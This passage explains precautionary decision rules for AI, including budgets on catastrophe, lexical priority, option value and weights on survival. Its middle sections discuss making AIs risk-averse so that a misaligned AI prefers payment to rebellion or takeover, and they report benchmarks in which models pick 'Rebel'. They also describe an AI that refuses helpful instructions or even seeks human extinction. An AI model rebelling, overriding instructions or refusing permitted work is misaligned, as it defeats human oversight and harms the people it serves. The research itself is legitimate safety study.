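The alternation reflects a general feature of constrained MDPs. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under a budget may have to choose at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes definite choices. A designer who stops the training at an arbitrary round could therefore end up with an AI that always permits the technology. The AI also exceeds the budget in the early rounds and learns from this how heavily to penalize harm, which is a reason to train it only in simulation.

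Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, built this loop into a common type of learning algorithm. Their method subtracts λ times the harm from the reward at every step. One component, the critic, learns to predict the penalised reward, and another, the actor, uses these predictions to improve the policy. The critic learns fastest and λ changes most slowly, so the policy has time to adjust to each value of λ. They prove that the process settles on a policy within the budget, provided that every policy whose harm can't be reduced by a small change is already within the budget. The policy it settles on may not be the best one within the budget.

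Tessler and colleagues tested the adjustable penalty on six simulated robots that had to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. They compared it with penalties that stayed fixed throughout training. A fixed penalty of 0.1 was too low for a swimming robot, which used 32.8% torque, and too high for a cheetah-like robot, which used only 13.9% but earned practically no reward. With the adjustable penalty, the swimmer used 24% and earned more than four times as much reward. The cheetah earned a large reward but slightly exceeded the limit, at 26.7%. A two-legged walker, however, earned more reward and used less torque with the fixed penalty.

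Finding fixed weights by hand gets harder as the number of requirements grows. In work on video game characters, Roy and colleagues wanted an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They tried seven values for each penalty. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and performed well, but with all three, none of the 343 combinations did. Suitable weights may exist between the values they tried, but a designer who knows how often a harm is acceptable can specify that frequency directly and let the training program set the penalties.

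### When an average hides bad runs

An agent with a budget of 0.5 violations per run on average could meet it by committing 500 violations in one run out of a thousand and none in the rest. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) examines how trained agents spread their violations across runs of Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and develops technology. In the No Killing task, harmless creatures such as cows are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can farm plants instead. In the Sustainability task, each unit of wood the agent collects beyond the eighth in a run is a violation.

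The study compared four methods: fixed penalties, some of which ended the game after a violation; a range of fixed weights on violations; a budget for the average number of violations, with an adjustable multiplier; and a limit on violations in each game. Under the last method, the agent's score counted only while its violations stayed within the limit, and each violation also carried a small penalty. Singh and colleagues trained each version three times, for a billion steps each, then counted the violations in about 2,400 test games.

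On averages alone, the methods were indistinguishable, because they all offered the same trade-off between score and violations. The differences appeared when the study compared single games played by agents with similar average scores. In No Killing, the results were:

| Rule | Average score | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst 10% of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one per game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
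| Average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

An agent with no ethical rule scored 37.1 and killed in 95% of games. The agent with a limit killed in more games than the agent with a budget (56% against 48%), but almost never killed twice in the same game. The agent with a limit could also see its running total of violations, which might have explained its success. But when Singh and colleagues gave agents with fixed weights the same information, those agents' worst games hardly improved.

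The gap looks far larger in Sustainability. The agent with a budget committed more than one violation in 55% of games, compared with 10% for the agent with a limit. In their worst tenth of games, they averaged 3.73 and 1.14 violations. But with at least two violations in 55% of games, the agent with a budget must have averaged at least 1.1 per game, so even its average was above one. The figures for the agent with a limit are also hard to reconcile. If 10% of its games had two or more violations, its worst tenth should average at least 2, unless the results differed greatly between its three training runs. Singh and colleagues do report that one training run in this task collapsed.

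No Killing is therefore the better evidence, and the effect there is small. The agent with a budget broke no rule when it killed two creatures in one game, because its budget applied only to the average across games. This worries Singh and colleagues, who argue that good conduct in one game does not undo harm in another. Civilisation has only one run, so a low average across simulated runs does not help people who suffer a disaster.

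A designer can keep the budget but apply it to the tail instead of the mean. The constraint becomes CVaR_α(H) ≤ d, where the tail now consists of the most harmful runs. At a tail level of 1%, the tail averages 100 deaths for project A, 1 for project B and 50 for the project that might kill a million people. A tail budget of 10 deaths therefore allows only B, whereas a budget of 0.6 expected deaths also allowed the third project. Singh and colleagues mention this approach and a method called Sauté RL, which tells the agent how much of its budget remains so that it can stay within a cap in almost every run. They trained no agent with either method, so their results are evidence only against budgets on the mean.

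For extinction, a tail budget is equivalent to a risk limit. If H is 1 for extinction and 0 otherwise, the CVaR of H is P(C)/α whenever P(C) is below α. A tail budget of 0.5 at a tail level of 1% therefore limits the chance of extinction to at most 0.5%.

### Lexical priority

If a designer lowers the harm budget to the smallest chance of catastrophe that any option offers, the AI has to take the safest option, and benefit matters only when several options tie for safest. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary also compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. In 2021, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed lexical priority as a formal version of the precautionary principle.

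Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) explain in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* that the model gives each outcome two utilities. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The agent first compares options by the expected value of u₁, which is −P(C), where P(C) is the probability of catastrophe. It uses the expected value of u₂ only to break ties.

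The guardian AI therefore chooses Forbid, and would do so even if supervision cut the chance of catastrophe to one in a billion. Maximin also selects Forbid here, but the two rules differ when no option is completely safe. If Forbid carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe because the technology could have prevented some other disaster, maximin would rank all three options equally. Lexical priority would select Supervise, because its 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be the lowest.

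Daniel Steel and Bartha extended the model to several possible catastrophes in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). Stefánsson writes in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024) that their version minimises the expected number of equally bad catastrophes. If a catastrophe is "terminal", meaning that nothing afterwards makes a difference, their version minimises its probability instead. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of causing two disasters together and another has a 1.5% chance of causing one. If the disasters are regional famines, the second plan is better because it causes 0.015 disasters on average instead of 0.02. If a single disaster would end humanity, the first plan is better. The same difference between counting harms and limiting their probability separated projects A and B.

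### What Steel's proportionality adds

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel aims to answer a dilemma posed by critics of the principle. They argue that its weak form is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that its strong form is incoherent, because precautions have dangers of their own. A common reply is to ignore threats that fall below some threshold of evidence. Steel finds this inadequate because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may meet the same threshold.

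His own version has three parts. The first, a "meta" principle, excludes decision rules that let scientific uncertainty prevent action. The second, a "tripod", specifies the harm, the required evidence and the precaution, all of which can vary by case. The third, proportionality, combines his consistency test with efficiency, which means preferring the cheapest precaution that passes that test.

The lexical model has a counterpart to each part of the tripod. The harm condition determines which outcomes get a u₁ of −1. To see how the other parts fit, suppose Forbid carries a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. A rule against any chance of catastrophe would exclude all three options, so it fails the consistency test. Steel's procedure selects the least demanding standard of evidence that still leaves a precaution available. If that standard were an exact probability, it would be just above 0.05%,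 and only Forbid would pass. Lexical priority also selects Forbid, because it has the lowest chance of catastrophe. If several options were equally safe, Steel's efficiency test and u₂ would both favour the least costly one.

The two approaches can diverge because evidence often comes in rough grades. Steel's examples of knowledge conditions include a mere possibility of harm and "some scientific evidence" of it. Suppose there is some scientific evidence that Permit could lead to catastrophe, but for Supervise and Forbid a catastrophe is merely possible. Both precautions pass the same test, and efficiency favours Supervise because it preserves about 50 more units of benefit. An AI that applied lexical priority to exact probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05% would never compare those benefits. Steel's version is more moderate here only because someone has put the two probabilities in the same grade.

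### Coherence and absolute priority

Peterson's second theorem assumes that ordinary benefits can offset some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches reject that assumption by dropping the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that if we prefer C to B and B to A, then some gamble between C and A is as good as B. If A is extinction, B is life today and C is life with a cure for cancer, continuity implies that a small enough chance of extinction is worth taking for the cure. Under lexical priority, no chance of extinction is worth taking for the cure if we could avoid that chance by staying with B.

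The model keeps the other standard axioms, including transitivity, so its rankings are never circular. It also avoids Sunstein's objection that precaution rules out the precautions themselves. The agent compares the chance of catastrophe under every option, including the precautions, so there is always a safest option or a tie for safest. When no possible outcome is catastrophic, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne conclude that precaution can follow from a generalised theory of rational choice without a separate principle.

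This coherence requires giving safety absolute priority. Stefánsson had observed earlier that most defenders of precaution, including Steel, accept some trade-offs to avoid such absolutism. His objection to the lexical model uses the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Before its first test run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger. But under the lexical rule, a judge who gave the critics even a one in a trillion chance of being right would have had to stop the experiment, whatever its benefits.

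The judge could ignore chances below some threshold, but then one more dissenting scientist might push the estimate just over it, and that trivial change in the evidence would outweigh any benefit. Stefánsson considers making the threshold vague, but the judge can then accept a series of tiny increases in risk and end up choosing in a circle, like the AI that was offered ten technologies in turn. If the judge instead refuses to choose whenever it is unclear whether a risk is negligible, the result is paralysis.

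He raises a parallel problem for harms that come in degrees. If the number of patients in intensive care becomes catastrophic at some exact figure, one extra patient turns a risk that money can justify into one that it cannot. He grants that extinction may be different, since human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. For a guardian AI concerned only with extinction, the problem about small probabilities is therefore the more serious of the two.

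According to Stefánsson, Bartha and DesRoches defend their model mainly by arguing that it accurately describes how people reason about precautions in actual examples. They also make the practical argument that putting catastrophe first gives a simple reason to act when the probabilities and values are too uncertain for an expected utility calculation. Stefánsson agrees that people may often do better with the lexical model in such cases, though he does not believe it correctly describes what matters.

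The practical defence works better for a government with only rough evidence than for an AI that attaches an exact number to everything. Such an AI would hardly ever find two options equally safe, so u₂ would almost never affect its choice. It would give up 50 units of benefit to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.0999%, even if its estimates were far too inaccurate to distinguish the two. Its designer could tell it to treat estimates within a margin of error as ties. But then 0.10% may tie with 0.11%, and 0.11% with 0.12%, while 0.12% counts as worse than 0.10%. This could bring back the circular choices that Stefánsson describes.

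Absolute priority also leaves people's liberties unprotected. In 2016, the former French president Nicolas Sarkozy invoked the precautionary principle when he proposed detaining people whom the intelligence services suspected of being dangerous. The justice minister objected that this would undermine the presumption of innocence. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne address such conflicts by letting people count some moral wrongs as catastrophes too, and rank them above, below or at the same level as physical disasters. Without this change, an AI like Goertzel's would have to adopt any form of surveillance that reduced the chance of extinction at all. If its designer ranked mass detention at the same level as extinction, the AI could weigh one against the other, but the designer would have to specify their relative weights.

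## The view that survival belongs in an ordinary utility function

Bartha and DesRoches gave up the continuity axiom so that avoiding catastrophe could come first. The opposite view is that the axiom should stay and precaution needs no rule of its own. On this view, an agent is already as cautious as it should be if it gives extinction a low enough utility, takes account of what it will learn later and maximises expected utility.

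The case for putting survival in an ordinary utility function is strong. Once a catastrophe counted as −100,000 instead of 0, expected benefit alone favoured Forbid, without a tail level, risk limit or lexical ordering. Like an AI with lexical priority, an AI that maximises expected utility never ranks options in a circle, and it counts the dangers of precautions too. A slight change in an estimate can still flip its choice, but only between options it rates almost equally, so it loses little. For the Large Hadron Collider, it would give a one in a trillion chance of disaster a trillionth of the disaster's weight.

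The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the utility of extinction. If it is −10¹⁵, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction lowers expected utility by 1,000 units, and the AI becomes almost as unwilling to risk extinction as one that gives survival lexical priority.

### Option value

Some of the caution that people want a special principle to provide follows from ordinary arithmetic about timing. Suppose a company wants to release an engineered organism that nobody could recall, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. A safe organism brings 50 units of benefit in each of two years, and a dangerous one causes a loss of 600 units in whichever year the company releases it.

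Releasing the organism now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. If the regulator waits a year and learns nothing, releasing it then is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 600 = −15, so the regulator would never release it and would get 0. But if a study will reveal during the first year whether the organism is dangerous, the regulator can wait and release it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45.

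| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| No study, no recall | 30 | 0 |
| Study, no recall | 30 | 45 |
| Study, and a recall that limits the loss to 50 | 85 | 45 |

The study makes waiting the better choice, even though the regulator is neutral about risk and the chance of danger is still 10%. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In the last row, option value is no longer a reason for delay, because the regulator can release the organism, learn from the study and recall the organism if necessary.

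Option value can also count against a precaution. Charles Kolstad pointed out that a society that buys pollution controls and then learns that the damage is low can't quickly get its investment back. For extinction, option value supports a precaution only if the evidence can arrive before the disaster. A guardian AI has reason to forbid a technology temporarily if researchers can study the danger safely in the meantime, and much less reason if the only way to learn about the danger is to try the technology.

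Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, has proposed two narrower versions of it. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know too little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios. He gives three reasons for the second principle: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures whose benefits lie in the distant future, and the probabilities are sometimes unknown. An AI that calculated expected utility accurately would not make the first two mistakes, so only the third is a reason to go beyond expected utility.

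### When better science justifies more prevention now

Rio's rule against postponing measures is also about timing. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of better evidence justifies more prevention today. In their model, a society consumes an amount c₁ of a possibly toxic good now and c₂ later, and it chooses c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + E_y [ max over c₂ of E[ v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | y ] ]

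Here u and v are the utilities of consumption in the two periods, x is the unknown damage per unit, and δ is the share of the first period's consumption that is still toxic in the second. The society sees a research result y before it chooses c₂. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that have the same beliefs about x today, but one will get more informative research. They use "more scientific uncertainty" to mean that beliefs are likely to change more in the future.

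Better research has two opposing effects. It allows the society to match its later consumption to the true danger, so the society expects to be better off and can afford to consume more now. But its later consumption will also depend more on the news, which makes the future more variable, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now. Economists measure the two tendencies by

A = −v″/v′ (absolute risk aversion) and P = −v‴/v″ (absolute prudence)

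Better research reduces consumption now only if P is at least 2A. This condition is also sufficient when the risk is small, when the damage has only two possible levels, or when v belongs to a standard family in which 1/A changes linearly with consumption. Gollier and colleagues prove that for any v outside that family, better research sometimes reduces consumption now and sometimes increases it.

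A society with constant relative risk aversion γ would give up the same share of its wealth to avoid a given proportional gamble, however wealthy it is. For such a society, the condition requires γ to be below 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would take a value of about 30. If γ is exactly 1, the utility function is logarithmic and the research makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why several climate models with logarithmic utility found little effect from learning.

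Irreversibility strengthens the case for prevention if P is at least 2A. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, current consumption falls from 10 to 4 as the research goes from useless to moderately informative. If the society also cannot remove toxic stock faster than it decays, consumption falls to less than 2. With γ = 2, better research increases consumption, but this irreversibility reduces it, so the combined effect depends on how informative the research is.

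Expected utility therefore supports Rio's advice on timing only under certain assumptions about preferences. Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility favours flexibility, but they think the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" because of effects like these.

Henry and Henry object that the model leaves out the uncertainty the principle is about. The society in the model starts with a single probability for each level of damage, whereas the principle's historic wordings refer to cases where scientists cannot give one. Their planner without precaution maximises expected utility but considers only acts for which scientists can give the consequences definite probabilities. If scientific theories conflict about both the climate and a new energy technology, this planner keeps burning coal, because the results of switching to gas or funding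 research are ambiguous. Henry and Henry prove that ignoring such acts is suboptimal for a wide class of preferences. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, later listed ambiguity aversion as a third effect that may support the principle, after irreversibility and prudence.

### Caution from diminishing marginal utility

Expected utility allows an agent to be cautious about gains as well. If each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before, the agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. One function with this property is

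u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is the agent's wealth or benefit, and a larger value of a makes extra units lose their value faster. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because a is the same at every level of wealth. Reinforcement learning researchers know the equivalent rule as the entropic criterion, which ranks options by the average of an exponential of the outcome.

If we apply this function to benefit and set the catastrophe back to 0, the guardian AI permits the technology when a is below about 0.078, supervises it between 0.078 and 0.69, and forbids it above 0.69. At 0.078, a benefit of 60 has a utility of 0.991 and a benefit of 100 has a utility of 0.9996. The AI becomes cautious because the extra 40 units add almost no utility. The objection to Gardiner's condition about gains above a minimum also applies here, since those 40 units may include cures.

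CARA also fails Gollier and colleagues' test, because its prudence P equals its risk aversion A and is therefore less than 2A. A society with this utility function that expected better research would consume more of the suspect good now, unless irreversibility outweighed this effect.

Diminishing marginal utility changes the values of outcomes but not their probabilities. A rise in the chance of catastrophe from 0 to 1% therefore lowers expected utility as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the first rise lowers an option's value about twice as much as the second. The two kinds of caution are hard to tell apart in a single choice. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, note that someone who takes a small certain sum over a small chance of a fortune may dislike risk or may have no use for a fortune.

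### AIs that are risk-averse in resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AIs to approximate CARA over their own resources, such as money and computing power. This is a safeguard in case an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend and might rebel to pursue them. Developers would pay the AI to cooperate, so that it would have something to lose by rebelling.

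Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will get nothing if it fails. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, even a fully trustworthy developer would have to offer it more than half the universe. With CARA and a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, no prize has a utility above 1, so rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the AI thinks the developer is only 51% likely to pay, a promised payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394, or about 10 cents a day if paid as a continuing wage.

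The coefficient can vary widely. At one millionth per dollar, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the necessary payment is about $3.94 million, or a wage of $1,000 a day. If the coefficient is too high, the AI may prefer a small, likely gain from theft to a larger, less likely payment. An AI choosing between a 51% chance of the $394 payment and a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10 would steal once its coefficient exceeded about 0.07 per dollar.

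This is still expected utility maximization because the AI multiplies each outcome's utility by its ordinary probability. Its preferences satisfy the standard axioms, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Thornley and MacAskill see this as an answer to the worry that a clever AI would reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. The preference contains no inconsistency that would lead the AI to abandon it, even though it looks foolish.

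CARA also keeps an agent cautious when gambles are repeated. Many cautious agents refuse a favourable gamble once but accept a long series of it, so an AI with many copies might decide that all of them should gamble. An agent with CARA that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses the whole set. Its choices do not depend on how much it already owns, so trainers can check them without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns.

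### Objections to the proposal

The deal fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this for extremely powerful AIs, but expect weaker ones to come first, including earlier versions of the same AI during training. Developers could pay these weaker AIs to reveal their real goals or to do safety research. Outsiders could also bribe an AI that works for small sums. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size, so it would usually choose a developer with a record of paying.

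The most important objection for a guardian AI applies when the AI is risk-averse about human welfare and not just about its own pay. CARA utility is bounded above but not below. With a coefficient of 0.01, an outcome of −1,000 has a utility of about −22,000, while no outcome can have a utility above 1. An AI that applied this utility function to human welfare might refuse an instruction that would help people enormously because it slightly raised the chance of a hellish future. Thornley and MacAskill add that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out such a future.

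Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment lets the AI reduce the harm from a catastrophe, which it values almost as much as preventing one. If it expects to receive and spend its pay in at least 90% of the cases where a catastrophe occurs, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk by about 10. They concede that this solution is incomplete, because an instruction might multiply a very low risk by 1,000, and the AI would then need to be 99.9% sure of its pay. The reply is weaker still for extinction, since the AI would have to spend the money while there were still people to help. Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. By their own account, then, the Forethought proposal is a poor model for a guardian AI's main objective, though it could still limit the damage if that objective went wrong.

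### Small gambles in training, enormous ones in the test

Developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. In the test questions, the stakes rose by 98 orders of magnitude, to prizes so large that the prompt asked the model to treat them as quantities of resources far beyond today's world economy.

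Each test question had a "Cooperate" option, with a better chance of a smaller prize, and a "Rebel" option, with a worse chance of a much larger one. Zhang and colleagues counted Cooperate as correct because an agent with CARA and a coefficient of 0.01 would choose it. They compared these methods:

| Training method | How it works | Cooperate rate at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
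| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked cautious answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions the best options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to favour the better of two answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |

Smaller and larger Qwen models, and models from Google and Meta, gave similar results. The caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and a user's money. A separate model trained to score answers rated cautious reasoning above both reckless and overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

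Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. Even the best models chose Rebel in nearly a third of the highest-stakes questions. If an AI had a 30% chance of rebelling at each opportunity, independent of the others, it would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

Some of the learned caution also depended on the form of the questions. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, repeated three of the methods on newer models and changed the format. When a model had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, it often answered in the style of its training examples and put everything on the gamble. As an alternative, Dhoot and colleagues trained models to behave as if they always had a first-person description of a cautious character in front of them.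 Across several altered formats, the best versions of two Qwen models trained this way chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. On two Gemma models from Google, the earlier methods did as well or better. Character training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

A high Cooperate rate is weak evidence about how cautious a model is. With a coefficient of 0.01, $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995, so the target agent treats a million dollars and any larger sum as practically equal. At enormous stakes it takes the option with the better chance of a good outcome. A model could learn that rule without learning how much caution is right. Gambles close to the target agent's point of indifference test the degree of caution more directly, and the larger Gemma model with character training was too cautious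 on all of them.

With a fixed coefficient, a CARA agent gives up a larger share of the stakes for certainty as the stakes rise. If a gamble has even odds of paying half or one and a half times its average, an agent with a coefficient of 0.01 would give up about 1% of the average to avoid it when the average is $10, and almost 50% when the average is $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues put this gamble to models without special training in risk aversion. Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every level. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at the highest, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. These last three models grew more cautious as the stakes rose, but far more slowly than CARA requires. The same measurement on Zhang and colleagues' trained models would show whether training on $100 gambles had taught them the CARA curve or only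 the shortcut. The measurement uses hypothetical gambles, though, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

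## Which rule a weight on survival implements

A designer who gives extinction a very low utility and otherwise adds up benefits in the ordinary way gets the survival-weighted objective, E[B] − M × P(C). Depending on the size of M, the guardian AI's choices can match those of a risk limit, a harm budget or an order of priority, although the formula contains none of these rules.

In the running example, Permit scores 99 − 0.01M, Supervise scores 59.94 − 0.001M and Forbid scores 10. Permit brings 39.06 more units than Supervise and adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, so the two tie when M = 39.06 / 0.009 = 4,340. Supervise brings 49.94 more units than Forbid and adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so they tie when M = 49.94 / 0.001 = 49,940.

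| Survival weight M | Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Risk limits that give the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4,340 | Permit | 1% | 1% or more |
| 4,340 to 49,940 | Supervise | 0.1% | 0.1% up to 1% |
| Above 49,940 | Forbid | 0% | Below 0.1% |

An AI with a weight of 10,000 but no risk limit therefore makes the same choice as an AI with a risk limit of 0.5%.

### The constraint behind a weight

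Every weight M on survival implies a limit on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the AI's policy has the highest score for some M, and its chance of catastrophe is q. Any policy with more expected benefit and a chance of catastrophe no higher than q would score higher, so no such policy exists. The AI's policy is therefore also the most beneficial one under a harm budget of q. M acts as the Lagrange multiplier of this budget, which the designer never stated and can find only by working out what the AI will do.

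The implied budget changes when the options change. With M at 10,000, the AI switches from Supervise to Permit if the benefit of Permit rises from 100 to 152, and the implied budget goes from 0.1% to 1%. An AI with a risk limit of 0.5% would continue to supervise. The AI is right to accept more risk for more benefit if the designer chose 10,000 because a catastrophe is that bad, but if the designer chose it because it gave sensible answers in tests, the AI has exceeded a limit the designer cared about.

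*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for chance constraints. The agent tracks how much harm it has done so far and receives a penalty in every run where the total exceeds an allowed amount. If the penalty is the same for every such run, the agent's best policy is also the best one under a chance constraint. The risk limit of that constraint approaches zero as the penalty grows.

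They also show how to choose a penalty that guarantees a given risk limit. The argument compares the AI's policy with the best policy that never causes a catastrophe, which in the running example is Forbid, with a score of 10. The AI's policy must score at least 10, and its expected benefit cannot exceed 99, the most that any policy achieves. The penalty term M × P(C) is therefore at most 89, so

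P(C) ≤ 89 / M

A weight of 10,000 guarantees that the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.89%. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.5% requires a weight of 17,800, about four times the 4,340 that is enough in this example. The formula can make the AI too cautious. For a limit of 0.1%, it gives a weight of 89,000, which makes the AI choose Forbid even though Supervise meets the limit and brings almost 50 more units of benefit.

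The guarantee requires at least one policy with no chance of catastrophe. If every policy carried a risk of 0.2% or more, no weight could bring the risk down to 0.1%.

Different penalties correspond to different constraints. If the penalty grows with the amount by which a run exceeds the allowed harm, the agent behaves as if the average excess were capped. In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a high penalty and reduce it by 5% whenever the harm in every recent run has stayed below the allowed amount, rather than calculating it from these formulas.

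### Budgets that no weight reproduces

Every weight corresponds to a budget, but some budgets do not correspond to any weight. For example, with a budget of 0.55%, the best plan is the coin toss between Permit and Supervise, which has an expected benefit of 79.47. When M is 4,340, the extra risk of Permit exactly cancels its extra benefit, so both options and every mixture of them score 55.6, and the AI is indifferent between them. It always permits if M is slightly lower and always supervises if M is slightly higher.

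We can still use the weight of 4,340 to find how much benefit the budget allows. Adding the value of the budget, 4,340 × 0.0055 = 23.87, to the score of 55.6 gives 79.47, the expected benefit of the best plan. This agreement is called strong duality. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why strong duality does not solve the problem. The best plans under the budget are always among the highest-scoring plans at the right weight, but other plans may have the same score, including plans that exceed the budget.

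In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) describe the "scalarization fallacy", in which a designer calculates the correct Lagrange multiplier, uses it to combine reward and harm into one fixed reward, and expects an agent that maximises this reward to solve the constrained problem. The two problems generally have different solutions, because the constrained one may require random choices. They note an exception for limits close to the highest or lowest harm that any policy can cause, because either reward or harm then dominates.

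Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example that involves no catastrophe. A robot must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves by coin toss at every step, which divides the robot's time equally among the three places.

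Suppose a designer drops the requirements and instead gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step at the base and sets a fixed reward per step for each of the two regions. If both region rewards are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which is the most it can. If one region's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the robot stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same reward. No pair of region rewards gives the robot a reason to toss the coin.

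The same problem can allow a policy that is certain to fail. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Safe Value Functions* where an agent is allowed a small probability of failure, and the best policy takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. Only a penalty of 10 makes this policy optimal, but at that penalty, taking the dangerous action every time is optimal too. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

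A regulator may not mind losing the coin toss, but a weight can also exclude options that involve no randomization. Suppose the AI could license the technology to a few laboratories, with an expected benefit of 70 and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Under a risk limit of 0.5%, the AI would choose License, because it yields about 10 units more benefit than Supervise. But License scores higher than Supervise only if the weight M is below 2,515, and higher than Permit only if M is above 5,800. No weight satisfies both conditions, so an AI with a survival weight never chooses License.

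On a graph of benefit against risk, License lies below the straight line between Supervise and Permit. A weight can only select options that lie on or above every such line between two other options, so no value of M selects License. A designer who accepts a 0.5% risk but not a 1% risk has to state that limit explicitly, because no value of M expresses it.

### Prices that keep changing

If no fixed weight works, a designer can keep the weight changing. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train an agent to act well at every possible weight, then keep adjusting the weights while it runs. For example, if a robot has spent too little time in one region, the weight on that region rises until the robot goes there. They prove that under certain assumptions, such as the existence of a policy that meets every requirement by a margin, the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one.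 Its reward also comes close to the best possible.

This works for the robot because it can make up for lost time. A guardian AI that raised its survival weight only after a catastrophe would act too late. It could instead adjust the weight using its own estimates of the risk it had taken, but then the guarantee would be only as good as those estimates.

Moskovitz and colleagues instead want training to end with a single good policy. They trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looked steady when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The guardian AI switched between Permit and Supervise in much the same way while training adjusted its weight on harm. Standard methods guarantee only that the average over all of training approaches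 the best solution.

A standard method updates along the current gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. The proposed remedy instead uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path towards the solution. Both the policy and the multiplier need this change, because training can still cycle if only one of them has it. The proof that training converges covers an idealised version of the method, and the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

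### When the weight is very large

With a weight M above 49,940, the AI in the running example follows lexical priority, choosing the safest option and comparing benefits only if there would otherwise be a tie. In general, the AI follows this rule once M exceeds the extra benefit of every riskier option divided by its extra risk. If there are finitely many options, some finite weight is always enough.

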